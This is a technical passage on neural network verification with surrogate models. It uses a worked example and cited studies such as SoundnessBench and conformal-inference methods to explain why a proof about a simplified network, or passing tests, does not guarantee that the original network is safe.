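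g = 0.5 + 0.2m.

| Inputs | m | Original f | Surrogate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| all −1 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| all 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Since m is never below −1, g is never below 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which proves that the surrogate is positive on the whole region. The proof is correct for g, but the original, f, outputs −0.2 when all inputs are 1 and is negative whenever m is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

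The surrogate's error, g − f = 0.9m, has the same sign as m, so g is too high at some inputs in the full region and too low at others. If X contained only inputs with m ≤ 0, g would never exceed f, and the proof would carry over. The formula shows the sign of the error here, but in a network with many layers the sign would need its own proof.

### Why a counterexample can be rescued and a proof cannot

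A counterexample is a single input, so running the original on it once shows whether the original fails there. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls such an input an efficient proof of a SAT verdict for this reason. The check is valid regardless of how the solver found the input or how poor the surrogate was.

A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so no number of runs of the original can check them all. A single run can show that the proof does not carry over, as the all-ones input does above, but a successful run checks only one input.

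Complexity theory gives a related reason. The question "does a violating input exist?" is in the class NP, which means that a "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that finding equally short proofs for every "no" answer would amount to proving NP = coNP, a major open problem. Evidence for "no" may therefore be very long, even when the verifier works on the original network.

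Some verifiers produce machine-checkable proofs of UNSAT verdicts. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes them as trees that reproduce the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the remaining linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. For the surrogate g, one branch is enough. A violation would require 0.5 + 0.2m < 0. Multiplying m ≥ −1 by 0.2 gives 0.2m ≥ −0.2, and the two together give 0.3 < 0. This arithmetic is easy to check, but it doesn't use the frozen term's coefficient, −0.9. The proof would be the same if the frozen term were −0.1m, which would make f positive, or −5m, which would make f drop far below zero.

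In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) require two proofs, because a proof about the simplified network alone is insufficient. The first shows that the property holds for the simplified network, and the second shows that if it holds there, it also holds for the original. For f and g, the second proof cannot exist, because g satisfies the property and f does not. The paper sets out this framework but leaves a full implementation and evaluation for later, so it does not yet show how much computation the second proof takes in practice.

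### Replay, step by step

Running the original on a counterexample found on the surrogate is called replay. A careful replay has five steps:

1. Check that the input lies in the region X. A solver may return a value just outside it because of rounding.
2. Run the original network itself on the input, rather than the solver's version of it.
3. Calculate the severity, which is the amount by which the original's output breaks the property. For "at least 0", an output of −0.2 has a severity of 0.2.
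4. Compare the severity with any tolerance that the property allows. If the severity is larger, the counterexample is confirmed. If not, it is spurious.
5. Record the severity on both models and the difference between their outputs, as well as the verdict.

The numbers in the last step are worth keeping because the label "spurious" alone doesn't show how close a counterexample came to being a violation. The one frozen counterexample that Baheri and Laguna Peralta could not confirm still raised the original's mass by 0.02, so it would have counted as a violation with a tolerance of 0.01. Rounding can also decide the result when the output is very close to the limit.

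The annual verification competition applies much the same procedure to disputed verdicts, although its tools work on the original network. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that claims a violation to prove it. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ignore the tool's reported output and recompute it from the input. Since 2026, they have also required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. Relaxing those constraints would change the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another "refuted" it with an input outside the region.

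Replay is also useful when the original is too slow to test directly. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool for testing slow engineering simulations, including a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of behaviour. ARIsTEO runs the simulation a few times, fits a fast surrogate to the results, searches the surrogate for violations, and replays each one on the full simulation. On five public models, it found 23.9% more violations on average than S-Taliro, which searches the original directly, and took 31.3% less time to find them.

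On the industrial satellite model, ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements in both versions tested, taking about four hours for each. S-Taliro found none in four hours. The reported violations hold even though the surrogates had no proven direction of error, because each violation was confirmed on the original simulation. When ARIsTEO finds nothing within its budget, it returns an empty result rather than a verdict of safety.

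### A spurious counterexample says nothing about safety

If the property for the same f and g is instead "the output is at most 0.6", the surrogate violates it when all inputs are 1, where g = 0.7. Replaying this input on the original gives f = −0.2, which satisfies the property, so the counterexample is spurious. But the original still violates the property when all inputs are −1, where f = 1.2.

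The failed replay shows only that the original satisfies the property at that one input. Further replays would not help in this example, because the surrogate g exceeds 0.6 only when m is above 0.5, while the original f exceeds it only when m is below −1/7. Every counterexample that a solver could find on g is therefore spurious, even though f violates the property on a large part of the region.

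The program logics compare whole sets of results, so they can show that f violates the property even though the input found on g was spurious. The outputs of g range over [0.3, 0.7], which lies inside f's range of [−0.2, 1.2]. So f must also output 0.7 somewhere, which it does at m = −2/7, and it therefore violates the property. This argument is hard to use in practice, because showing that f reaches 0.7 usually means finding a violating input of f first.

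Search tools therefore have to change something after a failed replay. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network to imitate a software-controlled physical system. When a counterexample proves spurious on the real system model, their tool removes that input from the search region and tries again, until it finds a genuine violation or runs out of time. On the example above, this loop would never succeed, because infinitely many spurious inputs would remain after each removal.

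Menghi and colleagues' tool instead retrains the surrogate on the result of the failed replay. In the example, the original is known to output 0.5 when all inputs are 0, and in the replay it outputs −0.2 when all are 1. The straight line in m through these two points is 0.5 − 0.7m, which is the original. Real systems are rarely this simple, so retraining may take many rounds and may never remove the error. If the surrogate already has a proven direction of error, the usual response is to refine it while preserving that direction.

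### What a proof about the surrogate is still good for

A proof about a surrogate with errors in both directions suggests that the original may have the property too. This hypothesis can be worth testing, and an attack on the original may refute it quickly. In the running example, f falls steadily as the inputs rise, so gradient search would soon reach the negative outputs near the all-ones input. If attacks fail, an exact proof on the original may be worth trying, though each attempt may take hours of computation.

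The surrogate can also indicate where to search for violations. In a second method by Kundu and colleagues, the surrogate is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests. For each group, the tree predicts how far the system is from violating its requirement. If the tree predicts no violations, the tool still selects the group predicted to come closest to one, runs random simulations of the real system there, and retrains the tree on the results.

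A surrogate can guide the search to the wrong inputs. The surrogate g is lowest when all inputs are −1, so a search for negative outputs would start there. The original model f has its highest output, 1.2, at that point, so a few tests nearby would make f look very safe. Kundu and colleagues reduce this risk by retraining the tree on the simulation results, but the search still depends on how well the surrogate ranks the inputs.

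Deploying the surrogate itself is more reliable, because the certificate then covers the model that people use, and the proof doesn't depend on how the surrogate relates to the original network. Guidotti and colleagues intend this use for their pruned networks, as Shriver and colleagues do for their distilled ones.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural network controllers that play a game or balance a pole on a cart. Their method, VIPER, lets the current tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree with more weight on situations where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores on the three tasks, matching the networks they imitated.

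One task was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. Their first attempt produced a counterexample, even though the tree had a perfect score in play. The proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer, so the certificate covers the tree with the longer paddle.

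For the pole on the cart, the proof shows that the controlled system settles at its goal from a certain range of starting positions, but it uses a polynomial approximation of the physics. Because the tree was deployed instead of the network, the proof applies to the deployed controller, though it still doesn't account for differences between the approximate and the real physics.

The model that replaces the original need not be smaller. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a student with the same architecture as its teacher, which resists attacks well in tests but is hard to verify. One part of the training objective makes the student's predictions on attacked images match the teacher's predictions on clean ones. The other uses interval arithmetic to limit the student's worst-case error, which makes the student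 easier to verify. The verified bounds are computed without the teacher, so any certificate applies only to the student. Training for certification often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so the student also needs its own accuracy tests.

The same applies to g, which is certified to be positive and could safely replace f where only that property matters. But g outputs 0.7 where f outputs −0.2, and its output rises with the inputs while f's falls. If the frozen term had captured something real about the task, g would be the wrong model to deploy, despite its certificate.

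The original network can also stay in use alongside its surrogate. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a simple program from a neural controller and runs the two together. The program does not have to match the network's performance. *MoËT* (2019) describes the program as a shield. The system switches between the program and the network, and the safety guarantee covers the combination but not the network on its own.

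## How is the gap between surrogate and original measured?

A proof about a surrogate can carry over even when nobody knows the direction of the surrogate's error, as long as the error is small enough. Suppose a verifier has proved that g(x) ≥ γ on the whole region X, so that γ is the margin, and suppose that |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ at every input in X. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − δ ≥ γ − δ,

and the original is never negative if δ is no larger than γ. The difference between the two outputs is the approximation gap, and this argument needs its worst value over X. Papers often report a different number, usually an average over test inputs, like the mean squared errors that Shriver and colleagues give for their distilled networks.

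### Four quantities that go by the same name

In the running example, the original is f = 0.5 + 0.2m − 0.9m and the surrogate is g = 0.5 + 0.2m, where m is the mean of ten inputs between −1 and 1. The proof that g is at least 0.3 gives a margin of 0.3. The gap between f and g at any input is 0.9|m|. Suppose a tester draws each of the ten inputs uniformly and independently.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Claim it supports |
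|---|---|---|
| Average gap on samples | about 0.13 | how large the error typically is on inputs drawn this way |
| Largest gap among 5,000 samples | about 0.59 in a typical run | the worst gap is at least this large |
| Worst gap over the region | 0.9 | the property holds for the original, if this value is no larger than the margin |
| Share of inputs on which f and g disagree about the property | about 1 in 100,000 | how often the surrogate's verdict is wrong on inputs drawn this way |

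The original outputs −0.2 when all inputs are 1, even though the average gap of 0.13 is less than half the margin. The average is low because ten independent inputs tend to cancel out. Their mean m has a standard deviation of only 0.18 and comes close to 1 only if all ten inputs do. The gap is above 0.3 on about 7% of input vectors, but the average alone guarantees only that it reaches 0.3 on at most 0.13/0.3, or 44%, of them.

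An average also depends on where the samples lie. The frozen encoding of Baheri and Laguna Peralta matches the original exactly at its reference input, so samples close to that input give a small average gap even if the gap is large elsewhere.

The largest sampled gap, 0.59, gives a better warning here because it is well above the margin. In half of all runs with 5,000 samples, the largest sampled gap falls between 0.56 and 0.61. It is still too low, and taking more samples increases it only slowly, typically to about 0.81 with a billion samples.

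The size of the gap does not determine whether the two models agree on the property. When all inputs are −1, the gap is 0.9, but both outputs are positive, so the models agree. A gap of 0.01 can make them disagree at an input where the original's output is very close to 0.

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) defines one kind of surrogate by its worst-case error and another by its typical error. The surrogates in the paper predict how well a simulated run of a physical system, such as a vehicle, satisfies its requirement. A δ-surrogate is within δ of the true value at every parameter setting. A (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate is within δ of the true value with probability at least 1 − ε, for settings drawn from a stated distribution. By these definitions, g is both a 0.9-surrogate and a (0.3, 0.07)-probabilistic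 surrogate of f. Fan and colleagues introduced the probabilistic definition because a δ-surrogate can be hard to obtain.

### Searching for the largest gap

A tester can search for large gaps directly instead of relying on random samples. The gradient search that Baheri and Laguna Peralta used to find violations also works here, if each step increases the difference g − f instead of the violation.

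In the example, g − f = 0.9m, so raising any input raises the difference. With steps of 0.1 per input, the search reaches the all-ones input in at most 20 steps from any starting point. There it finds the true worst case of 0.9, a larger difference than a billion random samples would find.

This search uses the signed difference because a search on |g − f| that starts with a negative m would move to the input where all values are −1. The gap there is also 0.9, but g is lower than f, and an underestimate cannot invalidate a proof that the output is positive.

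The result is only a lower bound on the worst gap, because the search may miss inputs where the difference is larger. Consider two models with a single input x between −1 and 1, whose difference is 10 × ReLU(x − 0.9). The difference is 0 up to x = 0.9 and then rises to 1 at x = 1. A search that starts below 0.9 has no slope to follow, so it never moves. Since 95% of the region lies below 0.9, ten random starts all fail with a probability of about 60%, in which case the tester reports a gap of 0.

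A search can still save the effort of trying to prove a small enough δ. If it finds an input where g exceeds f by more than the margin, no such δ exists, and the inequality at the start of this discussion cannot establish the property. The original may still satisfy the property, because g may be far above the margin at that input.

### What turns samples into a proof

Samples say nothing about the inputs between them unless something limits how fast the difference can change. A Lipschitz constant does this. Write d = g − f, and let ‖x − y‖ be the largest change in any single input value between x and y. Then L is a Lipschitz constant for d on X if

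|d(x) − d(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X.

Now choose a grid of points such that every input in X lies within a distance r of some grid point. For any input x with nearest grid point p, the difference at x exceeds the difference at p by at most Lr, so

worst gap over X ≤ largest gap on the grid + Lr.

This bound covers every input, including untested ones. In the example, changing every input by at most r changes m by at most r, so L = 0.9. A spacing of 0.2 gives ten values per input, from −0.9 to 0.9, and r = 0.1. The largest gap on the grid is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and adding Lr = 0.09 gives 0.9, which is the true largest gap.

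The number of grid points determines how much computation is needed. Ten values for each of ten inputs make 10¹⁰ combinations, which take just under three hours at a million evaluations per second. With twenty inputs, it would take about three million years, and even small images of handwritten digits have 784 inputs, one per pixel. Halving the spacing with ten inputs multiplies the work by 1,024.

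The example doesn't need a fine grid because d is a straight line in m. A single grid point at the centre, with r = 1, also gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For real networks, L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the region, so Lr overstates the possible change almost everywhere else, and only a fine grid keeps Lr small.

The Lipschitz constant of the difference also needs a proof. The largest slope seen on samples is another lower bound, so using it would reintroduce the original problem. One safe choice is the sum of the two models' Lipschitz constants. In the example, f changes by at most 0.7 per unit of m and g by at most 0.2, and their sum of 0.9 is exact because the two slopes have opposite signs. When the surrogate is good, however, the sum is far too large. If the surrogate were 0.5 − 0.69m, the true constant for the difference would be 0.01, but the sum would be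 1.39. Differential verification avoids much of this overestimation by following both networks through the same calculation. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilistic methods partly because Lipschitz estimates can be impractical or far too pessimistic.

With a proven Lipschitz constant for f, the same grid argument would also work on f directly, without a surrogate. Working with the difference between f and the surrogate helps only if that difference varies less than f does, so that a coarser grid is enough.

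### Conformal inference: ranking the errors

Conformal inference bounds how often the gap exceeds a given value, rather than how large it can get. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* why the ranks of the recorded errors are enough for this. Suppose the recorded errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Then the next error is equally likely to take any rank. With 99 recorded errors, the next has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest, whatever the network or the shape of the error distribution.

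Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, combined this idea with a surrogate to predict where a physical system can go. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, applied it to networks that assign a class, such as "sky" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. The procedure has six steps:

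1. Draw training inputs from the region, run the original on them, and train a small network or linear model to reproduce the outputs.
2. With a sound verifier, compute a set that contains every output of this surrogate on the region.
3. Draw m fresh inputs from a chosen distribution, run both models, and record the errors. The inputs have to be fresh because the surrogate was fitted to the old ones and is likely to do unusually well on them.
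4. Reduce the errors on each input to one score. For each output k, take the distance of the error from its average on the training data and divide it by τₖ, the largest such distance in the training data. The score R is the largest result over all outputs.
5. Sort the m scores and choose the one at rank ℓ, close to the top. Call it R_ℓ.
6. Inflate the surrogate's output set by τₖR_ℓ in both directions for each output k, after shifting it by the average error.

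If a new input's score is at most R_ℓ, all its errors lie within the added allowance, and the original's output lies in the inflated set. Step 2 holds for every input, so the only random part is whether the score is at most R_ℓ.

The single score in step 4 avoids a problem with many outputs. A network for lung images in this work produces 262,144 numbers per image. If each number had its own bound with a 0.001 chance of failure, adding the chances would give an upper limit of about 262 on the probability that any bound fails, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

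### The two-level guarantee

The ranked score R_ℓ depends on which m inputs the tester happened to draw, and an unlucky draw could make it too small. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two probabilities:

Pr[ Pr[ f(x) is in the inflated set ] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − β.

The inner probability concerns a new input x from the same distribution, and ε is the tolerated miscoverage, the share of inputs whose outputs may fall outside the set. The outer probability concerns the draw of the m fresh samples, and β is the chance that the inner claim fails for the samples drawn. β comes from a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, but a simple count gives the same number.

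In one of their settings, m = 200,000, ℓ = 199,998 and ε = 0.0001. Consider the worst 0.01% of all possible scores. The inner claim fails only if R_ℓ lies below this group, and since only two samples rank above R_ℓ, at most two of the 200,000 samples can then have come from the group. The expected number is 200,000 × 0.0001 = 20. The chance of seeing two or fewer when 20 are expected is approximately

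β ≈ e⁻²⁰ (1 + 20 + 20²/2) = 221 × e⁻²⁰ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The confidence is 1 − β, or about 0.9999995, which agrees with the published figure, so about one such draw in 2.2 million would give a set that misses more than 0.01% of the outputs.

Hashemi and colleagues tested this setting on a ReLU network with 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers and two outputs. They first used a constant surrogate equal to the network's average output. Of a million new random inputs, 13 produced outputs outside the resulting set, while the guarantee allows for 100. Lowering ε fiftyfold, to 0.000002, required 8,464,287 samples at a similar confidence level.

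### What the guarantee leaves out

All these probabilities refer to inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, so they may provide little information about the worst case. In the running example, suppose the surrogate for f is the constant 0.5, and we inflate its output by the largest error found on 5,000 uniform inputs. Since f differs from 0.5 by 0.7|m|, this error is typically about 0.46, which gives a set from 0.04 to 0.96. With 99.3% confidence, a set built this way contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of uniform inputs. This guarantee is correct, and the typical set contains only positive numbers, but f still outputs −0.2 on the all-ones input, which an adversary would choose.

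The frozen surrogate g gives a less informative result than the constant. Its largest error on 5,000 samples is typically 0.59, so its proven range of 0.3 to 0.7 grows to between −0.29 and 1.29, which doesn't show that the output is usually positive. Because g rises with m while f falls, the constant, which ignores the inputs, predicts f better than g does. The guarantee still holds with a poor surrogate, but the inflated set is wider, which is why Hashemi and colleagues require a useful surrogate to be reasonably faithful to the original.

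Some methods allow for inputs that differ from the sampled ones, within limits. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, consider a system simulated under one distribution and used under another. They measure the shift by the total variation distance τ between the two distributions of errors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. To cover a share δ of real cases using L simulated ones, they raise the rank to

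ℓ* = (L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(δ + τ), rounded up.

With 1,000 samples and a target of 95%, the usual rank is 951. A shift of 0.03 raises it to 982. A shift of 0.05 would require rank 1,003, but there are only 1,000 samples, so the method gives no bound. An adversary who always picks the input with the largest error creates a shift close to 1, which is far too large for this kind of correction to handle.

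### From a trained surrogate to a clipping block

The surrogate must be accurate enough to keep the errors small in step 1 and simple enough to analyse in step 2, and these demands conflict. *PCA-DDReach* reports that a single surrogate for a long trajectory becomes so large that accurate methods for computing its output set are infeasible, so looser over-approximations are needed. To address this, it trains a separate small model for each stretch of the trajectory.

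Segmentation networks are also difficult because they have so many outputs. One network for street scenes gives 12 class scores for each pixel of a 720 × 960 image, or 8,294,400 numbers. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi and colleagues use a clipping block instead of a trained surrogate network because, they say, it stays close to the original and its set of possible outputs is known in advance.

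The block works on the original network's outputs. Hashemi and colleagues run the network on the training inputs and take the convex hull of the outputs, the set of all their weighted averages. For a new input, they run the original again. If its output lies inside the hull, the surrogate returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the surrogate clips it to the nearest point of the hull. Finding that point takes too much computation with millions of outputs, so they first use principal component analysis to compress the outputs to the few directions in which the training outputs vary most. The remaining error comes from the compression and the clipping.

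With a single output, the hull is an interval. If the training outputs of f in the running example range from 0.05 to 0.95, the clipped surrogate equals f wherever f's output is within that range. On the all-ones input, f returns −0.2 and the surrogate returns 0.05, an error of 0.25. Conformal inference then estimates how often errors of a given size occur.

This surrogate is no simpler than the original, because it contains the original. Step 2 no longer requires verifying a network, since the hull bounds the surrogate's outputs by construction. But the hull is built from sampled outputs, so whatever the method establishes about other inputs depends on the ranked errors. The method is entirely statistical, whereas the trained version included a proof about a separate network.

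The sampling approach works on networks that proof-based tools could not handle. Hashemi and colleagues applied it to three segmentation networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters, using 8,000 fresh samples and rank 7,999, which gives 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. Average analysis times ranged from 5.6 to 18.3 minutes, while two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on the same hardware.

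The bounds were also reasonably tight in the one case the researchers examined closely. They sampled a million perturbed versions of a street scene, and the observed outputs spanned about 53% of the width of the bounds. About three in a million outputs fell outside the bounds.

### Learning a surrogate together with its error bound

Other methods learn the surrogate and its error bound from the same samples. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) presents DeepPAC, whose surrogate is an affine model, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. DeepPAC looks for the affine model with the smallest λ such that surrogate and network differ by no more than λ on every sample. It uses scenario optimisation, which guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the difference exceeds λ on at most a stated share of all inputs. Such a bound is called "probably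 approximately correct" (PAC).

An affine model is easy to check because one step of interval arithmetic gives its exact lowest value over a region like the one in the example. If this value is greater than λ, the network's output is positive for all but the stated small share of inputs. On the running example, λ would be 0 because f is itself affine, and the lowest value of −0.2 would reveal the violation. For a real network, λ is larger. The paper reports that DeepPAC scales well to large networks and proposes more complex surrogates as future work.

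A single error bound for a whole region has to allow for the places where the surrogate is least accurate. Geng and colleagues instead divide the state space and compute a separate conformal bound for each part, so that large errors in one part don't loosen the bounds in the others. They study vehicles that estimate their position from camera images or laser measurements, where the error depends on the vehicle's state, for example because images blur at high speed. In their two case studies, the separate bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method that varied the bounds over time.

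Fan and colleagues use a surrogate to predict a score that is positive when the system meets its requirement, and conformal inference to put an interval around the prediction. If the interval is positive throughout a region, they label the region safe, with the stated probability, and if it is negative throughout, they label it unsafe. They split the region only if the interval contains 0, then sample each part again, which also gives the surrogate more data where it was inaccurate.

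Splitting the region can expose failures that samples from the whole region would almost never hit. In the running example, the corner where every input is between 0.5 and 1 receives about one in a million uniform samples. A tester who sampled only this corner would find that f is negative on about 78% of the inputs. But cutting each of the ten input ranges into four equal parts produces 1,048,576 boxes of this size, and each needs its own samples. Fan and colleagues therefore switch to a Gaussian process, a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty at every point, and use that estimate to decide where to split next.

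## Why can a surrogate's proof agree with every test and still not be a guarantee?

In the running example, a verifier can prove that the surrogate g = 0.5 + 0.2m is always positive, and 5,000 random tests of the original f = 0.5 − 0.7m will usually all pass. But the original outputs −0.2 when all ten inputs are 1. A developer who has only the proof and the test results cannot detect this failure, because a safe original could produce the same results.

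A surrogate's proof can agree with every test because violations are rare, because the tests only cover inputs on which the surrogate is accurate, or because the original has the property. Agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Rare violations

The original f is negative when m, the mean of the ten inputs, is above 5/7. To see how often random inputs get there, measure how far each input xᵢ falls short of 1 by tᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)/2. If xᵢ is uniform between −1 and 1, then tᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. Since m equals 1 minus twice the average of the tᵢ, it exceeds 5/7 exactly when

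t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀ < 10/7.

The chance that ten such numbers add up to less than s is s¹⁰/10! when s is at most 1. For s = 10/7 the formula needs a correction, but this changes the result by less than 0.01%. The failure rate is therefore

(10/7)¹⁰ / 10! ≈ 35.4 / 3,628,800 ≈ 0.0000098,

or about 1 in 100,000. The chance that 5,000 independent tests all pass is

(1 − 0.0000098)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.049) ≈ 0.95.

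A tester would need about 307,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

The failure rate drops sharply as the number of inputs grows. The same function fails on 1 in 7 random tests with one input, about 1 in 25 with two, and about 1 in 2 billion with twenty. The worst output is −0.2 in every case, so a very low failure rate does not mean the failures are mild.

Passing tests put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is about 3/5,000 (0.06%) or higher, 5,000 tests all pass with probability at most about 5%. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the original fails on less than 0.06% of inputs drawn in the same way. The claim is true of f, whose failure rate is about sixty times lower, but f is still unsafe.

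More tests lower this limit but never bring it to zero. After a million passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. The conformal bounds described earlier also limit how often something goes wrong, but they don't rule it out.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable if inputs arrive independently and at random, but in many applications they don't. Neighbouring pixels brighten together, for example, so an input vector with all its values near 1 may be far more common in use than in the tests.

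### A shared blind spot

The functions f and g differ by 0.9|m|. When m is between −1/3 and 1/3, this difference is at most the proven margin of 0.3, so f cannot be negative there.

About 93% of uniform random inputs lie in this band, where the tests were bound to pass. Those tests would also have passed if the frozen term had behaved like −0.9m inside the band and dropped to −100 outside it. They confirm that the surrogate is accurate near its reference input but provide no information about the rest of the region.

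A typical input is a sensible reference because it makes the surrogate accurate where most inputs lie. Test sets also consist mostly of typical inputs, so neither the proof nor the tests show how the original behaves on unusual inputs.

Extra tests may not help. Suppose the tester samples only inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 because those seem typical. The mean m then never exceeds 0.2, so f passes every test, however many are run.

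### An original that is safe for another reason

Suppose the original is instead

f′ = 0.5 + 0.2m − 0.1m.

The original network's output now ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so it is safe and passes every test. The surrogate g and its proof stay the same, because neither depends on the frozen term's coefficient. It is now correct to conclude that the original's output is positive, but the proof about g does not establish this.

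If retraining moves the coefficient from −0.1 to −0.9, the network becomes unsafe, but the solver still receives the same g and returns the same proof. An exact proof about f′ would not carry over to the retrained network, because a verifier run on that network would find the violation.

### Eight frozen proofs and eight violations

The neural operator study leaves open which explanation applies. All eight frozen proofs of positivity agreed with the test set, which is the only check of positivity that Baheri and Laguna Peralta report for the larger originals. However, eight of the ten small networks violate positivity.

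If the larger networks violated positivity as often as the small ones, about six of the eight frozen proofs would be wrong about the originals. This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks are different and the larger ones may be safe. If they do have violations, the fields that cause them may make up only a tiny part of the admissible region. The proofs and the tests could also miss the same violations if the reference input and the test fields are all fairly ordinary.

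### Strong searches can miss violations too

A deliberate search for violations is much more powerful than random testing, but it can also miss them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to catch verifiers that give false "holds" verdicts, provides clear examples.

According to Troxell and colleagues, most benchmarks lack known answers, so the organisers of the annual verification competition treat a network as robust if no tool finds a counterexample. A false "holds" verdict therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation.

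In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. No participant found a counterexample, but Zhou and colleagues write that the reported proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Their benchmark avoids this uncertainty by including queries with a known violation. They trained 26 small image-style classifiers, covering nine architectures, to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. Each network has ten regions with a planted counterexample, for a total of 260. Each input has only 10 to 75 numbers.

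Zhou and colleagues then attacked all 260 regions with two methods. One was a gradient search with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, whereas the neural operator study used 10 starting points and 100 steps. The other, AutoAttack, combines several search strategies. The attacks succeeded in 54 regions, which the researchers removed from the benchmark. Both attacks failed in the other 206, although each of those regions contains a known counterexample.

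The hidden counterexamples lie just across the boundary between right and wrong answers. On one network, their average distance to the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026, while inputs in a region could move by up to 0.5.

These figures show that a network can be unsafe even when millions of search steps fail to find a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks specifically to resist such attacks, so the figures don't measure how often a search fails on ordinary networks.

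### How verifiers performed on SoundnessBench

Any "holds" verdict on a region with a hidden counterexample is false. Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting the problem, so the table gives two figures for each of those two.

| Verifier | Queries with a hidden counterexample | False "holds" verdicts | Affected networks |
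|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 7 or 10 | two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 206 | 4 or 10 | two with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | two vision transformers, one network with tanh activations |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | none |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not process the vision transformers, so they have fewer queries. No verifier gave a false "holds" verdict on the plain ReLU networks without average pooling.

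The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are another example of a shared blind spot. Both tools used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds, and the library contained an error. Their agreement was therefore not independent confirmation, even though different research groups develop them.

The error concerned average pooling, in which a network moves a window across an image and replaces the values inside with their average. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it produced incorrect bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

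The verifiers' own searches also missed most of the hidden counterexamples. On 72 queries from three of the nine architectures, no verifier found any.

An unsound verifier could still pass SoundnessBench if its error is small enough. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the bounds in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT too narrow, then ran both tools on four of the benchmark's networks. The benchmark revealed the fault only when they had shrunk the bounds by at least 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool.

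The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. The other five tools with results found between 0 and 14. A failed search by one of the weaker tools would therefore have been very poor evidence that no violation existed.

### How much is agreement worth?

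Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. For a surrogate proof together with a set of passed tests, the relevant number is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(proof and passes, if the original is safe) / P(proof and passes, if the original is unsafe).

The new odds that the original is safe are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 100 turns even odds into 100 to 1.

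The proof about g does not change the ratio in the running example. Freezing either f or f′ at the all-zero input gives the same surrogate, so the solver finds the proof both times. Only the tests can distinguish f from f′. A safe original passes all of them, and the table gives the probability that an unsafe one does too.

| Failure rate if the original is unsafe | Chance that 5,000 random tests all pass | Likelihood ratio |
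|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | about 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 1.05 |
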